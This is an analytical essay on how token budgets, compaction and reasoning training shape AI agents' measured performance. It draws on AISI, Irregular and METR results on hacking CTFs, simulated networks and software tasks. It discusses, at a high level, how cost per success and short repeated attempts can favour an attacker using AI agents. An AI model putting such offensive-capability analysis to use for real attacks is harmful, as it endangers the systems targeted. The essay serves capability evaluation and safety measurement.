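The largest jump in Irregular's scores came in December 2025, when the company also gave models far more turns per challenge. Until then, testers had little reason to expect a higher limit to help much. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), many earlier models stopped making progress early in a run, so a larger budget mostly increased the cost of failed runs.

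### Why long runs used to be wasted

Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, from late 2025, reports that as their context windows filled up, models attacking networks lost track of which machines they had found, what they had tried and how each system had responded. They recovered badly from errors and often failed to notice that a strategy could not work. They also planned poorly over long runs and drifted into steps that did not help them reach the goal. Models were usually good at single steps, such as writing a correct command or reading a log, but bad at working out what to test next. An agent with these weaknesses will use much of a larger token budget repeating itself.

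Long runs also use tokens quickly because the agent rereads its history at every step, and the total token count includes that text each time. Suppose each command and its output add 2,000 tokens to the history. The agent reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and so on, so n steps use about 1,000n² tokens. A budget of 2 million tokens covers only about 45 steps. After 65 steps, the history is 130,000 tokens long and the agent has used 4.3 million.

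Compaction limits this growth. In the same example, condensing the history to 10,000 tokens each time it reaches 130,000 would let a run of 50 million tokens last about 700 steps. But the summary may leave out something the agent will need later, such as a password that seemed useless when the agent found it.

### What AISI and Irregular found

AISI and Irregular each ran part of their private hacking tests on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and used compaction. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns and used a method similar to compaction.

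The newer models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed. Older models also benefited, but less. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' abilities.

The testers got a score for every budget from a single set of runs. They let each attempt continue to the limit and noted when it succeeded, so the score at 2 million tokens is the share of attempts that had succeeded by then. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which compares attacking and defending agents, recommends this approach because it compares a model with itself on the same run. One drawback is that an agent might behave differently if it knew it had only 2 million tokens, for example by submitting its best guess before running out. That matters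 little in a CTF, where a guess is almost worthless.

### A constant gain per doubling

AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, which means that each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The larger budget is 25 times the smaller one, or about 4.64 doublings, so the gain per doubling is

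(30 − 5) / log₂(50/2) = 25 / 4.64 ≈ 5.4 percentage points

Gains of the same size require more and more tokens. Raising the score by 5.4 points takes an extra 2 million tokens per attempt when the budget starts at 2 million, and an extra 25 million when it starts at 25 million. If each doubling continued to add 5.4 points, reaching 50% would take about 660 million tokens. The pattern can't continue forever, since no score can pass 100%. AISI also warns that its samples are too small to estimate the true success rates precisely.

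The token budget can still change a safety decision. A developer that tested this model at 2 million tokens might conclude that it was well below a risk threshold, even though it would cross that threshold at 50 million.

### Cost per success

A success rate of 1.7% sounds harmless, but it may not be if attempts are cheap. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* therefore proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This is the same as the average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. On one of Irregular's cryptography challenges, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of attempts at an average of $3.81 each:

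$3.81 / 0.017 ≈ $224

On a harder challenge, which involved moving between machines and exploiting a known flaw, the model succeeded in 4.16% of attempts. Each attempt cost $40.18 on average, so a success cost $965.

Successful attempts cost less than the average attempt, at $2.87 on the first challenge and $7.15 on the second. An agent stops when it succeeds but otherwise may continue until it reaches the limit. A lower limit might therefore have saved a lot of money on the second challenge. If no successful attempt cost more than $10, stopping every attempt at $10 would have cut the cost per success to $240 or less.

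AISI and Irregular expected the cost per success to fall and then rise as token budgets grow, and their results on difficult challenges followed this pattern. With a very small budget, hardly any attempt succeeds before the budget runs out, so nearly all the money goes on failures. A larger budget lets the quickest attempts succeed. Beyond some point, most of the extra money goes on attempts in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake or met a problem it can't solve.

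The logarithmic rule is enough to produce this dip. The table applies the rule to AISI's illustrative case, on the assumption that each attempt ends as soon as it succeeds.

| Token budget per attempt | Success rate | Average tokens per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 million | 1.3% | 93 million |
| 2 million | 5.0% | 39 million |
| 3 million | 8.1% | 36 million |
| 10 million | 17.5% | 51 million |
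| 50 million | 30.0% | 129 million |

The model uses the fewest tokens per success when each attempt is limited to about 3 million tokens, though it still fails more than nine times out of ten. A tester who wants to know the most a model can do needs the larger budget, but an attacker who only wants to use fewer tokens per success might do better with many short attempts. These figures are averages over many tasks, though, and repeating 3-million-token attempts will not solve a task that takes 30 million.

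Like pass@k for large k, cost per success is most useful for judging attackers who can tolerate failed attempts. Because prices change, Irregular suggests that testers report token counts as well as dollars. It also suggests reporting how much was spent on any challenge a model never solves, because a failure after $2 is much weaker evidence that the model can't solve it than a failure after $10,000. Long attempts were affordable at the prices AISI paid. An attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, but total costs are higher because a good estimate needs many tasks and several attempts at each.

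### Seven tests with a similar method

The March study covered only hacking. In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues, mostly at AISI, published *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, which tested whether larger budgets help in other fields too. They ran Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on five tests, with five attempts per task under each of two conditions. All six models used high reasoning effort and the same ReAct-style scaffold.

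The researchers combined three simple ways of using more tokens. They raised the budget to between 5 million and 30 million tokens per attempt and compacted the history whenever it passed 130,000 tokens. They also let the model submit up to 999 answers per attempt, though another model ended the attempt if it classified three or more submissions in a row as equivalent.

In one condition, the model was told after each submission only that its answer had been saved. In the other, it was told whether the answer was correct or, on the medical test, which gives partial credit, how many points it had earned. A fully correct answer ended the attempt. The table shows the average rise in score, across models and both conditions, from the budget that testers usually allow to the largest budget in the study. For the first two tests, the usual budget is the upper end of an estimated range.

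| Test | Usual budget | Largest budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

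The gains on the two programming tests are small partly because the usual budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these tests by about 25%. Most of that increase occurs within the usual budget. The 11.7-point gain on FrontierMath is less certain than it looks because the study used only 12 problems, so the gain amounts to between one and two problems.

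McFadyen and colleagues also analysed earlier AISI results on two hacking tests. Ten models, from o3 to Claude Mythos Preview, had attempted 71 CTFs with up to 50 million tokens, and five had attempted the simulated company network with up to 100 million. The models always received feedback on whether they had succeeded.

All ten models were still improving on the CTFs at 50 million tokens, and all six were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million. On the company network, three of the five were still improving at 100 million. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview levelled off because it was already completing most of the steps. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier than most newer ones. Results on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro varied by model, and on HealthBench every model levelled off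 within the usual 16,000 tokens.

A model could count as "still improving" with a very small gain. The researchers used the term for any model whose score rose by at least 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling of the budget. That is only 0.3 points per doubling. With 71 CTFs and five attempts at each, two successes during the last doubling, out of 355 attempts, are enough.

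Newer models did not improve simply by using more tokens. The researchers fitted a trend to the CTF results by release date. Over the year from o3 to Mythos Preview, the share of challenges that a model solved in at least two of five attempts rose by about 49 points. The newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest on the challenges it could solve. This comparison covers different sets of challenges, since newer models tend to solve harder ones, but on the 27 challenges that every model could solve, the newest still used about 40% as many tokens as the oldest. Newer models were also more consistent on the challenges they could solve.

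### One long attempt or several short ones

A tester can spend 10 million tokens on one long attempt or on ten attempts of 1 million each. McFadyen and colleagues used their existing runs to estimate the score each option would give at the largest budget. The scores for ten attempts are pass@10, which counts a task as solved if any of the ten succeeds.

| Test | One long attempt | Ten short attempts |
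|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench Hard | 50.1% | 78.4% |

Ten short attempts did much better on the two question-and-answer tests, where the agent loses nothing by starting over. On the other three tests, the agent has to build something up over many steps, and short attempts caught up only when the total budget was close to the maximum. On SWE-Bench Pro, for example, they pulled ahead somewhere between 23 million and 30 million tokens.

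Newer models gained less from splitting the token budget across several attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did better with one long attempt. The researchers did not run this comparison on the hacking tests. A long attack is probably more like the programming tasks than the exam questions, because an agent that starts over loses access to the machines it has broken into.

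Even the newer agents slow down eventually. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) followed four agents for up to 100 million tokens on 14 open-ended problems, such as making a program run faster. Each solution got a score instead of a pass or fail, so the researchers could see when an agent was still improving. They compared this progress with the best result from separate attempts.

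The comparison has a neat mathematical form. Suppose one person makes n separate attempts at a problem and another makes m, and each keeps their best. Every attempt is equally likely to be the best of all n + m, so the first person wins with probability n / (n + m). Someone with ten times as many attempts therefore wins 10 times out of 11. On the Elo scale, which chess uses for its ratings, the difference is

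400 × log₁₀(n/m)

or 400 points for every tenfold increase in attempts, whatever the problem.

At small budgets, several agents improved faster than this, so continuing a session was better than starting again. After the first few compactions, they improved no faster than this, and often more slowly. On a shape-packing puzzle, Liu and colleagues found that dividing 100 million tokens among three sessions scored 264 Elo points higher than one long session, which corresponds to winning about 82% of comparisons, and 355 points higher than ten short sessions. They also studied programming contests in which the best human contestants kept improving for days after the agents levelled off. None of these problems involved hacking, but the results suggest that compaction only partly solves the problem of keeping track of a long run.

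### Why it helps if the agent can check its work

AISI thinks extra tokens help most in fields like hacking, where an agent can test its work and recover from mistakes. A hacking agent usually finds out whether an attack worked, because the server either returns the protected file or refuses, and the agent can use that result to decide what to try next. In a medical conversation, the model gets no sign that its advice was incomplete, so it has less to gain from continuing.

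McFadyen and colleagues' results with and without feedback give some support to this explanation. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the models had no tools for checking their answers, further submissions raised the success rate by 9.3 points without feedback and by 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was correct. On TerminalBench and FrontierMath, where the models could run code, feedback did not significantly affect whether they eventually succeeded.

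The other two tests fit this explanation less well. Models can also run code on SWE-Bench Pro, yet feedback helped there (16.0 points against 12.7), perhaps because the hidden tests cover cases that the agent didn't check. On HealthBench, telling the model its score made no significant difference, so feedback that an answer is poor doesn't always help a model find a better one.

The scores without feedback are also somewhat inflated, because an attempt counted as a success if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong answer. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most of the tests. This isn't a problem in a CTF, where the flag shows whether the attempt succeeded.

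Whether agents can check their answers may also explain why larger budgets helped more on an attack test than on a defensive one. *Beyond Success Rate* tested agents with larger budgets on Cybench, the attack test, and BOTS v1, a test of defensive investigation. On Cybench, larger budgets raised success rates, but unevenly. Most models gained little after about 50 tool calls, while DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving new challenges after 800. On BOTS v1, the extra budget brought no meaningful improvement. An agent that reaches a plausible but wrong conclusion in an investigation may get no sign of the mistake, but the two tests also differ in many other ways.

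### Longer tasks need more tokens

Larger budgets also help because some tasks simply take a lot of work. AISI took 78 of its own CTFs and 211 of METR's software tasks and found the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve each. It compared these figures with how long the task would take a skilled person. The tokens grew as a power of the human time, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0:

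tokens ∝ (human time)^0.7 to (human time)^1.0

With an exponent of 1, a task that takes a person an hour needs 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, compared with about 18 times as many for an exponent of 0.7. AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures seem to rise faster than the formula, so they are only a rough guide. The formula may understate how quickly token needs grow with task length, because the data leave out tasks that needed more tokens than the testers allowed.

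If tasks in a test vary widely in length, this relation helps explain the logarithmic rule, since each doubling of the budget gives models enough tokens for another group of tasks. It also means a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's simulated company network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with less than 30 million tokens. Estimates of the longest task a model can complete therefore also depend on the budget.

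Human time predicts token use much less well for individual tasks. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) examined 500 software bugs that experts had sorted by how long a person would need to fix them. The rank correlation between those time ratings and the tokens agents used was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. About 7% of the bugs rated under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average bug rated over an hour. Most of these bugs cover a narrower range of lengths than AISI's data, and the study measured the tokens agents typically used rather than the fewest they could have used. Both differences would weaken the correlation.

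Greenblatt (2026) points out in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that agents may use more tokens because testers allow more for the same task or because the agents are doing larger tasks. Higher spending limits AI's usefulness less if the work has grown along with it. AISI's budget curves measure the effect of allowing more tokens, because the tasks stay the same.

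### How much is due to reasoning training

These studies show that newer models use large token budgets better than older ones. The main comparisons are between older and newer reasoning models, so they can't show whether reasoning training caused the improvement or how a chat model would have done with 50 million tokens and compaction.

One set of AISI results does include a chat model, GPT-4o. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated networks, and finds that performance rose with the logarithm of the token budget, without levelling off. In a later version of the chart, which The Decoder describes in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* (2026), GPT-4o levels off early while the newest models continue to climb. We would expect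 this if reasoning training made long runs useful. But GPT-4o is also much older than those models and had less training as an agent, so the chart can't separate these causes.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, looked at models from before and after the first reasoning model, mostly on question-and-answer tests. In every period, scores eventually levelled off as models used more tokens. Newer models could generally use more tokens before their scores peaked, but the gain per extra token showed no consistent trend. The analysis compares different models at different budgets, so these results may partly reflect which models happened to use the most tokens.

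The scaffold is another possible cause. AISI says it can't determine how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the model, although newer models gained more than older ones with the same type of scaffold. Irregular reports that average success on its hardest challenges rose from near zero in mid-2025 to about 60% by late autumn. It credits a combination of better reasoning, training data and scaffolds.

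Results from software engineering suggest that changing the scaffold or raising the token budget may not help much. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming scaffold, and in a simple ReAct loop, and found no clear difference. GPT-5 also did no better in OpenAI's Codex than in METR's scaffold. When METR raised the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, the length of task it could complete barely changed. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, the month when AISI says the change in hacking began, so this suggests that the gains depend on the kind of task as well as the model.

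Larger budgets can't explain all the recent progress in hacking either. *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that by May 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were succeeding almost every time on the longest of AISI's narrow hacking tasks with only 2.5 million tokens. The models themselves had also improved. Training on long agent tasks is a plausible cause, especially since OpenAI had begun training models to work with compaction in November 2025. None of these studies gave a large budget to both a chat model and a reasoning model built on the same base.

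AISI found that newer models did worse than the models before them on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test. Average scores can rise even when a model can no longer solve particular tasks reliably, so a newer model may not do better on a kind of attack where its predecessor scored low.

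## Whether progress sped up when reasoning models arrived

An effect of reasoning training could also show up as faster progress after OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. A single test rarely tracks progress for long enough to check this, because its scores stay near zero for years and then quickly approach 100%. Researchers therefore use the time horizon, which puts weak and strong models on one scale. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a given probability, such as 50% or 80%.

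### How testers estimate a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It uses tasks that a program can score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of regularly updated results, describes the method:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes 1 hour and another takes 4, the result is 2 hours.
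2. An agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the 50% time horizon, and the length at which it crosses 80% is the 80% time horizon.

One way to write the curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 1/2. In METR's first paper, 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which implies that b is about 0.86. The table uses this value for a model with a 50% horizon of one hour.

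| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 91% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 8% |

The best models of early 2025 had horizons of about an hour. According to Live Science's *AI can handle tasks twice as complex every few months*, models in METR's first study succeeded nearly every time on tasks under 4 minutes and about 10% of the time on tasks over 4 hours. Actual success rates therefore fell a little more steeply with task length than this table shows.

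A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

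METR's human times also come from professionals who have about five years of relevant experience on average but have never seen the project before. Someone who already knew the code would often finish much sooner.

### The cyber estimates

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies the method to the institute's own CTFs. AISI timed human experts on over a third of them and used experts' estimates for the rest. It reports 80% horizons and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time. Under these conditions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

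In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. The British government publicized this figure in December, in the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026, AISI had a new estimate of 4.7 months for the period since reasoning models emerged in late 2024. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows each year by a factor of 2^(12/d):

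8 months: 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8

4.7 months: 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9

Over two years, the slower trend would multiply the horizon by 8 and the faster one by about 34.

The newer estimate doesn't depend much on any one model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But the trend starts when reasoning models arrived, so it doesn't show whether earlier chat models improved more slowly. The older 8-month estimate suggests that they did, although AISI based both estimates on few models.

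Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend, partly because the two models failed so few of its tasks. The suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest was 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth as well once AISI removed the token limit. Fitting a logistic curve to find the task length at which success drops to 80% requires failures, so the upper limits of these two models' horizons are very uncertain.

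An independent estimate from July 2025 casts some doubt on a speed-up in hacking. Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, used five sets of tasks, including Cybench, and found that 50% horizons had doubled about every five months from GPT-2, released in 2019, to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025. That is close to AISI's figure for reasoning models, but most of the period came before them.

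The early part of Peters's trend is weak, however, because it uses three models to cover the years from 2019 to early 2024, and Peters gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 a score of zero on every CTF without running them. Peters, a software engineer, also estimated most of the human times with help from an AI model. The best models' horizon was only six minutes, a tenth of what METR had found for software. Peters thinks one reason may be that the estimates relied on the first solve times of elite CTF teams, who are probably much faster than the professionals METR hired.

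### The software estimates

METR's first paper showed little sign of a speed-up. It came out in March 2025, six months after o1-preview, and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of that trend.

In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates after expanding its task set from 170 to 228 tasks. The table shows the doubling time of the 50% horizon for three overlapping periods.

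| Models released | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks | Yearly growth, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

With either set of tasks, growth is faster in more recent periods, as we would expect if progress sped up in 2024, but the exact rates are much less certain. Switching to the larger set shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, mostly because METR's estimates for early models fell and those for recent models rose. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the two sets measure slightly different things.

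AISI also calculated a software trend from METR's data to compare with its own hacking trend. Counting from o1-preview and using 80% horizons, it found a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. This is close to the 4.7 months for hacking, which makes it less likely that the fast hacking trend is an accident of AISI's tasks. The two trends are not fully independent, because they share many of the same models and METR's tasks include some cybersecurity.

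By May 2026, METR was warning that its existing tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported results from longer and harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. They found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth per year, and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. This is much faster than the seven months in METR's first paper, but slower than the 89 days (2.9 months) in its January update. Because the tasks changed, these figures don't show whether growth sped up or slowed down during 2026.

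The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, suggests a similar pace. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, says that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024 by Epoch AI's estimate. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, they have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, gives a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The doubling times would then be

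12 × 5/14 ≈ 4.3 months

12 × 5/16.4 ≈ 3.7 months

The agreement with METR is partly built in, because the rule of thumb comes from the models METR tested.

### Epoch AI's comparison of trends

None of these doubling times shows that reasoning models were responsible. A smooth curve that bends upward would also look faster in recent years, even if nothing special happened in late 2024. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared these possibilities on four measures of progress:

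- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index of several mathematics tests
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write code to classify data

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a single straight line, which means constant progress (or, for METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale, a constant doubling time). Another used separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models, allowing for both a sudden jump and a change of pace. A third could change slope at one date, which the fitting procedure chose, but only if the data justified the change.

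The other five curves bent upward gradually. From gentlest to sharpest, they were a straight line plus a small logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola, y = a + b/(t₀ − t), which goes to infinity at the date t₀.

A more flexible curve can usually fit past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early results and measured its errors on later ones. Then it added one more result to the early group and repeated the process. The main score was the typical error over the following six months. Epoch AI also left out individual models, or blocks of data, to see whether a different curve would perform best.

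On three of the four measures, the two separate lines gave the best predictions. Reasoning models had a one-time jump in performance and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. For example, if chat models' horizons doubled every 8 months, reasoning models' horizons would double every 2.7 to 4 months.

It is useful to separate the jump from the faster trend because a jump alone can look like a lasting speed-up. Suppose horizons double every six months throughout a two-year period, but halfway through, a new method also doubles them overnight. A single straight line fitted to the whole period by least squares has a slope of

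2 + 1.5 × 1/2 = 2.75 doublings per year

or one every 4.4 months. The pace before and after the jump was the same, so a forecast based on this line would be too high. METR's figures for models released since 2024 may have this problem, since that period includes both chat models and reasoning models. AISI's 4.7 months is less exposed to it because the trend starts with the first reasoning models.

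Besides the two-line description, several of the upward-bending curves predicted well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate. Progress may instead have sped up gradually, starting before o1. Epoch AI's conclusions held when it prepared the data in four different ways, for example by using only the main releases of three large developers, so they are less likely to depend on which models it included.

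WeirdML V2, the fourth measure, showed no speed-up, and a single straight line predicted its results best. Models get only five chances to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such restricted conditions. If that is right, much of the speed-up elsewhere may depend on practice with similar tasks or on being able to test and retry.

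The simpler explanation is that Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML V2 results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the trend hard to detect. The result is therefore weak evidence that progress on this test did not speed up.

### Work that is harder to check

The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, as they are in CTFs. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work without a clear test of success.

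For its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new AI tests, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Agents' performance can be uneven even within one company, as OpenAI's figures for its own research show. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, estimates that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Rates from OpenAI and iXBT show that the kind of work mattered at least as much as its length.

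| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run models for users | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds rates for broader categories: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Ease of checking can't fully explain these differences, because infrastructure has the lowest rate even though it involves writing code, which is usually easier to test than an answer to a technical question.

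By October, agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had on tasks of two to four hours in March. If the tasks were comparable, agents' time horizon had more than doubled in seven months. But OpenAI warns that researchers could have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved, so the tasks may not have been comparable.

A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours is also far below what METR's 27-hour horizon would suggest. The gap is also wide at an 80% success rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that agents reach that rate on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while the horizons extrapolated from METR's tests are 33 and 41 times as long.

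Part of the gap arises because an expert who knows the project may need only a tenth as long as METR's newcomers, so the same task counts as shorter inside OpenAI. The rest may come from unclear instructions, broken tools and the greater messiness of real work. The essay adjusts its OpenAI figure for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible, but the size of that adjustment is uncertain. It also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than expected from METR's trend. Agents' abilities at work may therefore be growing more slowly than their test results suggest.

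### Other explanations for the faster trends

Even on programming and mathematics, the timing can't show that reasoning training alone caused the speed-up. Epoch AI notes that within a few months, models began writing out long chains of thought, developers did more reinforcement learning, and models used more computation while working on a task. Its line for reasoning models measures the combined effect of these changes, and because the line continues into 2026, it also includes the effects of later ones, such as the training on tool use that began with o3 and the move to compaction.

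*METR Time Horizons*, an essay about the January 2026 update, attributes the faster growth to developers scaling up reinforcement learning. It puts growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. A developer can expand reinforcement learning quickly while it takes up a small part of the computing budget, by moving resources from other work. Once it takes up a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026 still amounts to about tenfold growth a year, so the predicted slowdown had not appeared by then.

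AI systems now do part of the research that improves them, which may be another cause of the most recent progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much this had sped up work at Anthropic. According to the summary in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Anthropic's internal measure of capability rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and METR judged that AI assistance probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026.

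Outsiders can't properly check this judgment, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The same essay cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. Either way, a faster trend in 2026 is poor evidence about the effect of a training method that arrived in 2024.

#### Token budgets

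Horizons also depend on how many tokens the tester allows. AISI found that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% cyber horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. That is 2.8 doublings, equivalent to about 13 months of progress at one doubling every 4.7 months. The 14-hour figure is probably extrapolated beyond the available tasks, since the longest task in AISI's earlier estimates took 12 hours.

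The budget affects the trend as well, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, AISI's cyber trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. To see how much that matters, a doubling time of 4.7 months would become

4.7 / 1.6 ≈ 2.9 months

and yearly growth would rise from 5.9-fold to about 17-fold. There is no single correct rate of progress in hacking, only a rate for a given budget.

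Larger budgets do not explain AISI's 4.7-month estimate, however, because every model had the same limit of 2.5 million tokens. Growing budgets could account for some of the increase in METR's horizons, because METR checks whether each model had a sufficient budget instead of holding all of them to one low limit.

#### Human timings

The human times are least certain for the long tasks that now matter most. In January 2026, METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more but had timed people on only 5 of them and used estimates for the rest. AISI had only a few human timings for its six longest tasks.

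Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace human workers. It objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people, and that the tasks are unrealistic in ways such as having no other agents to cooperate or compete with and rarely penalizing mistakes. These are strong objections to treating a 10-hour horizon as the ability to do 10 hours of someone's job. They matter less for the doubling time, because if every human time were twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same.

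Errors that grow with task length change the trend. Suppose the true horizon doubles four times in two years, or once every 6 months. If METR's time estimates are accurate for short tasks but twice too long for the longest ones, only the newest models' horizons will be twice too long. The measured trend will then show five doublings in two years, or one every 4.8 months. Estimates that are too short for the longest tasks would hide a speed-up.

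The small number of long tasks also makes individual horizon estimates very imprecise. METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. Lee thinks the recent speed-up may be a statistical artifact. This is a reasonable doubt about the last few points on METR's chart, but a weaker objection to the change in late 2024, when horizons were still under an hour and METR had many more tasks near the models' limits.

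## 2026: attacks on whole simulated networks

By May 2026, AISI's separate hacking challenges had become too easy to rank the best models, but the institute also had two cyber ranges. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explains that the institute started building ranges because the public CTF challenges it had first adapted were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models, and poorly represented the monitoring that real attackers face.

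### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's first range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections, according to The Decoder. Experts arranged its weaknesses into the 32-step attack, which includes figuring out how an unfamiliar program works.

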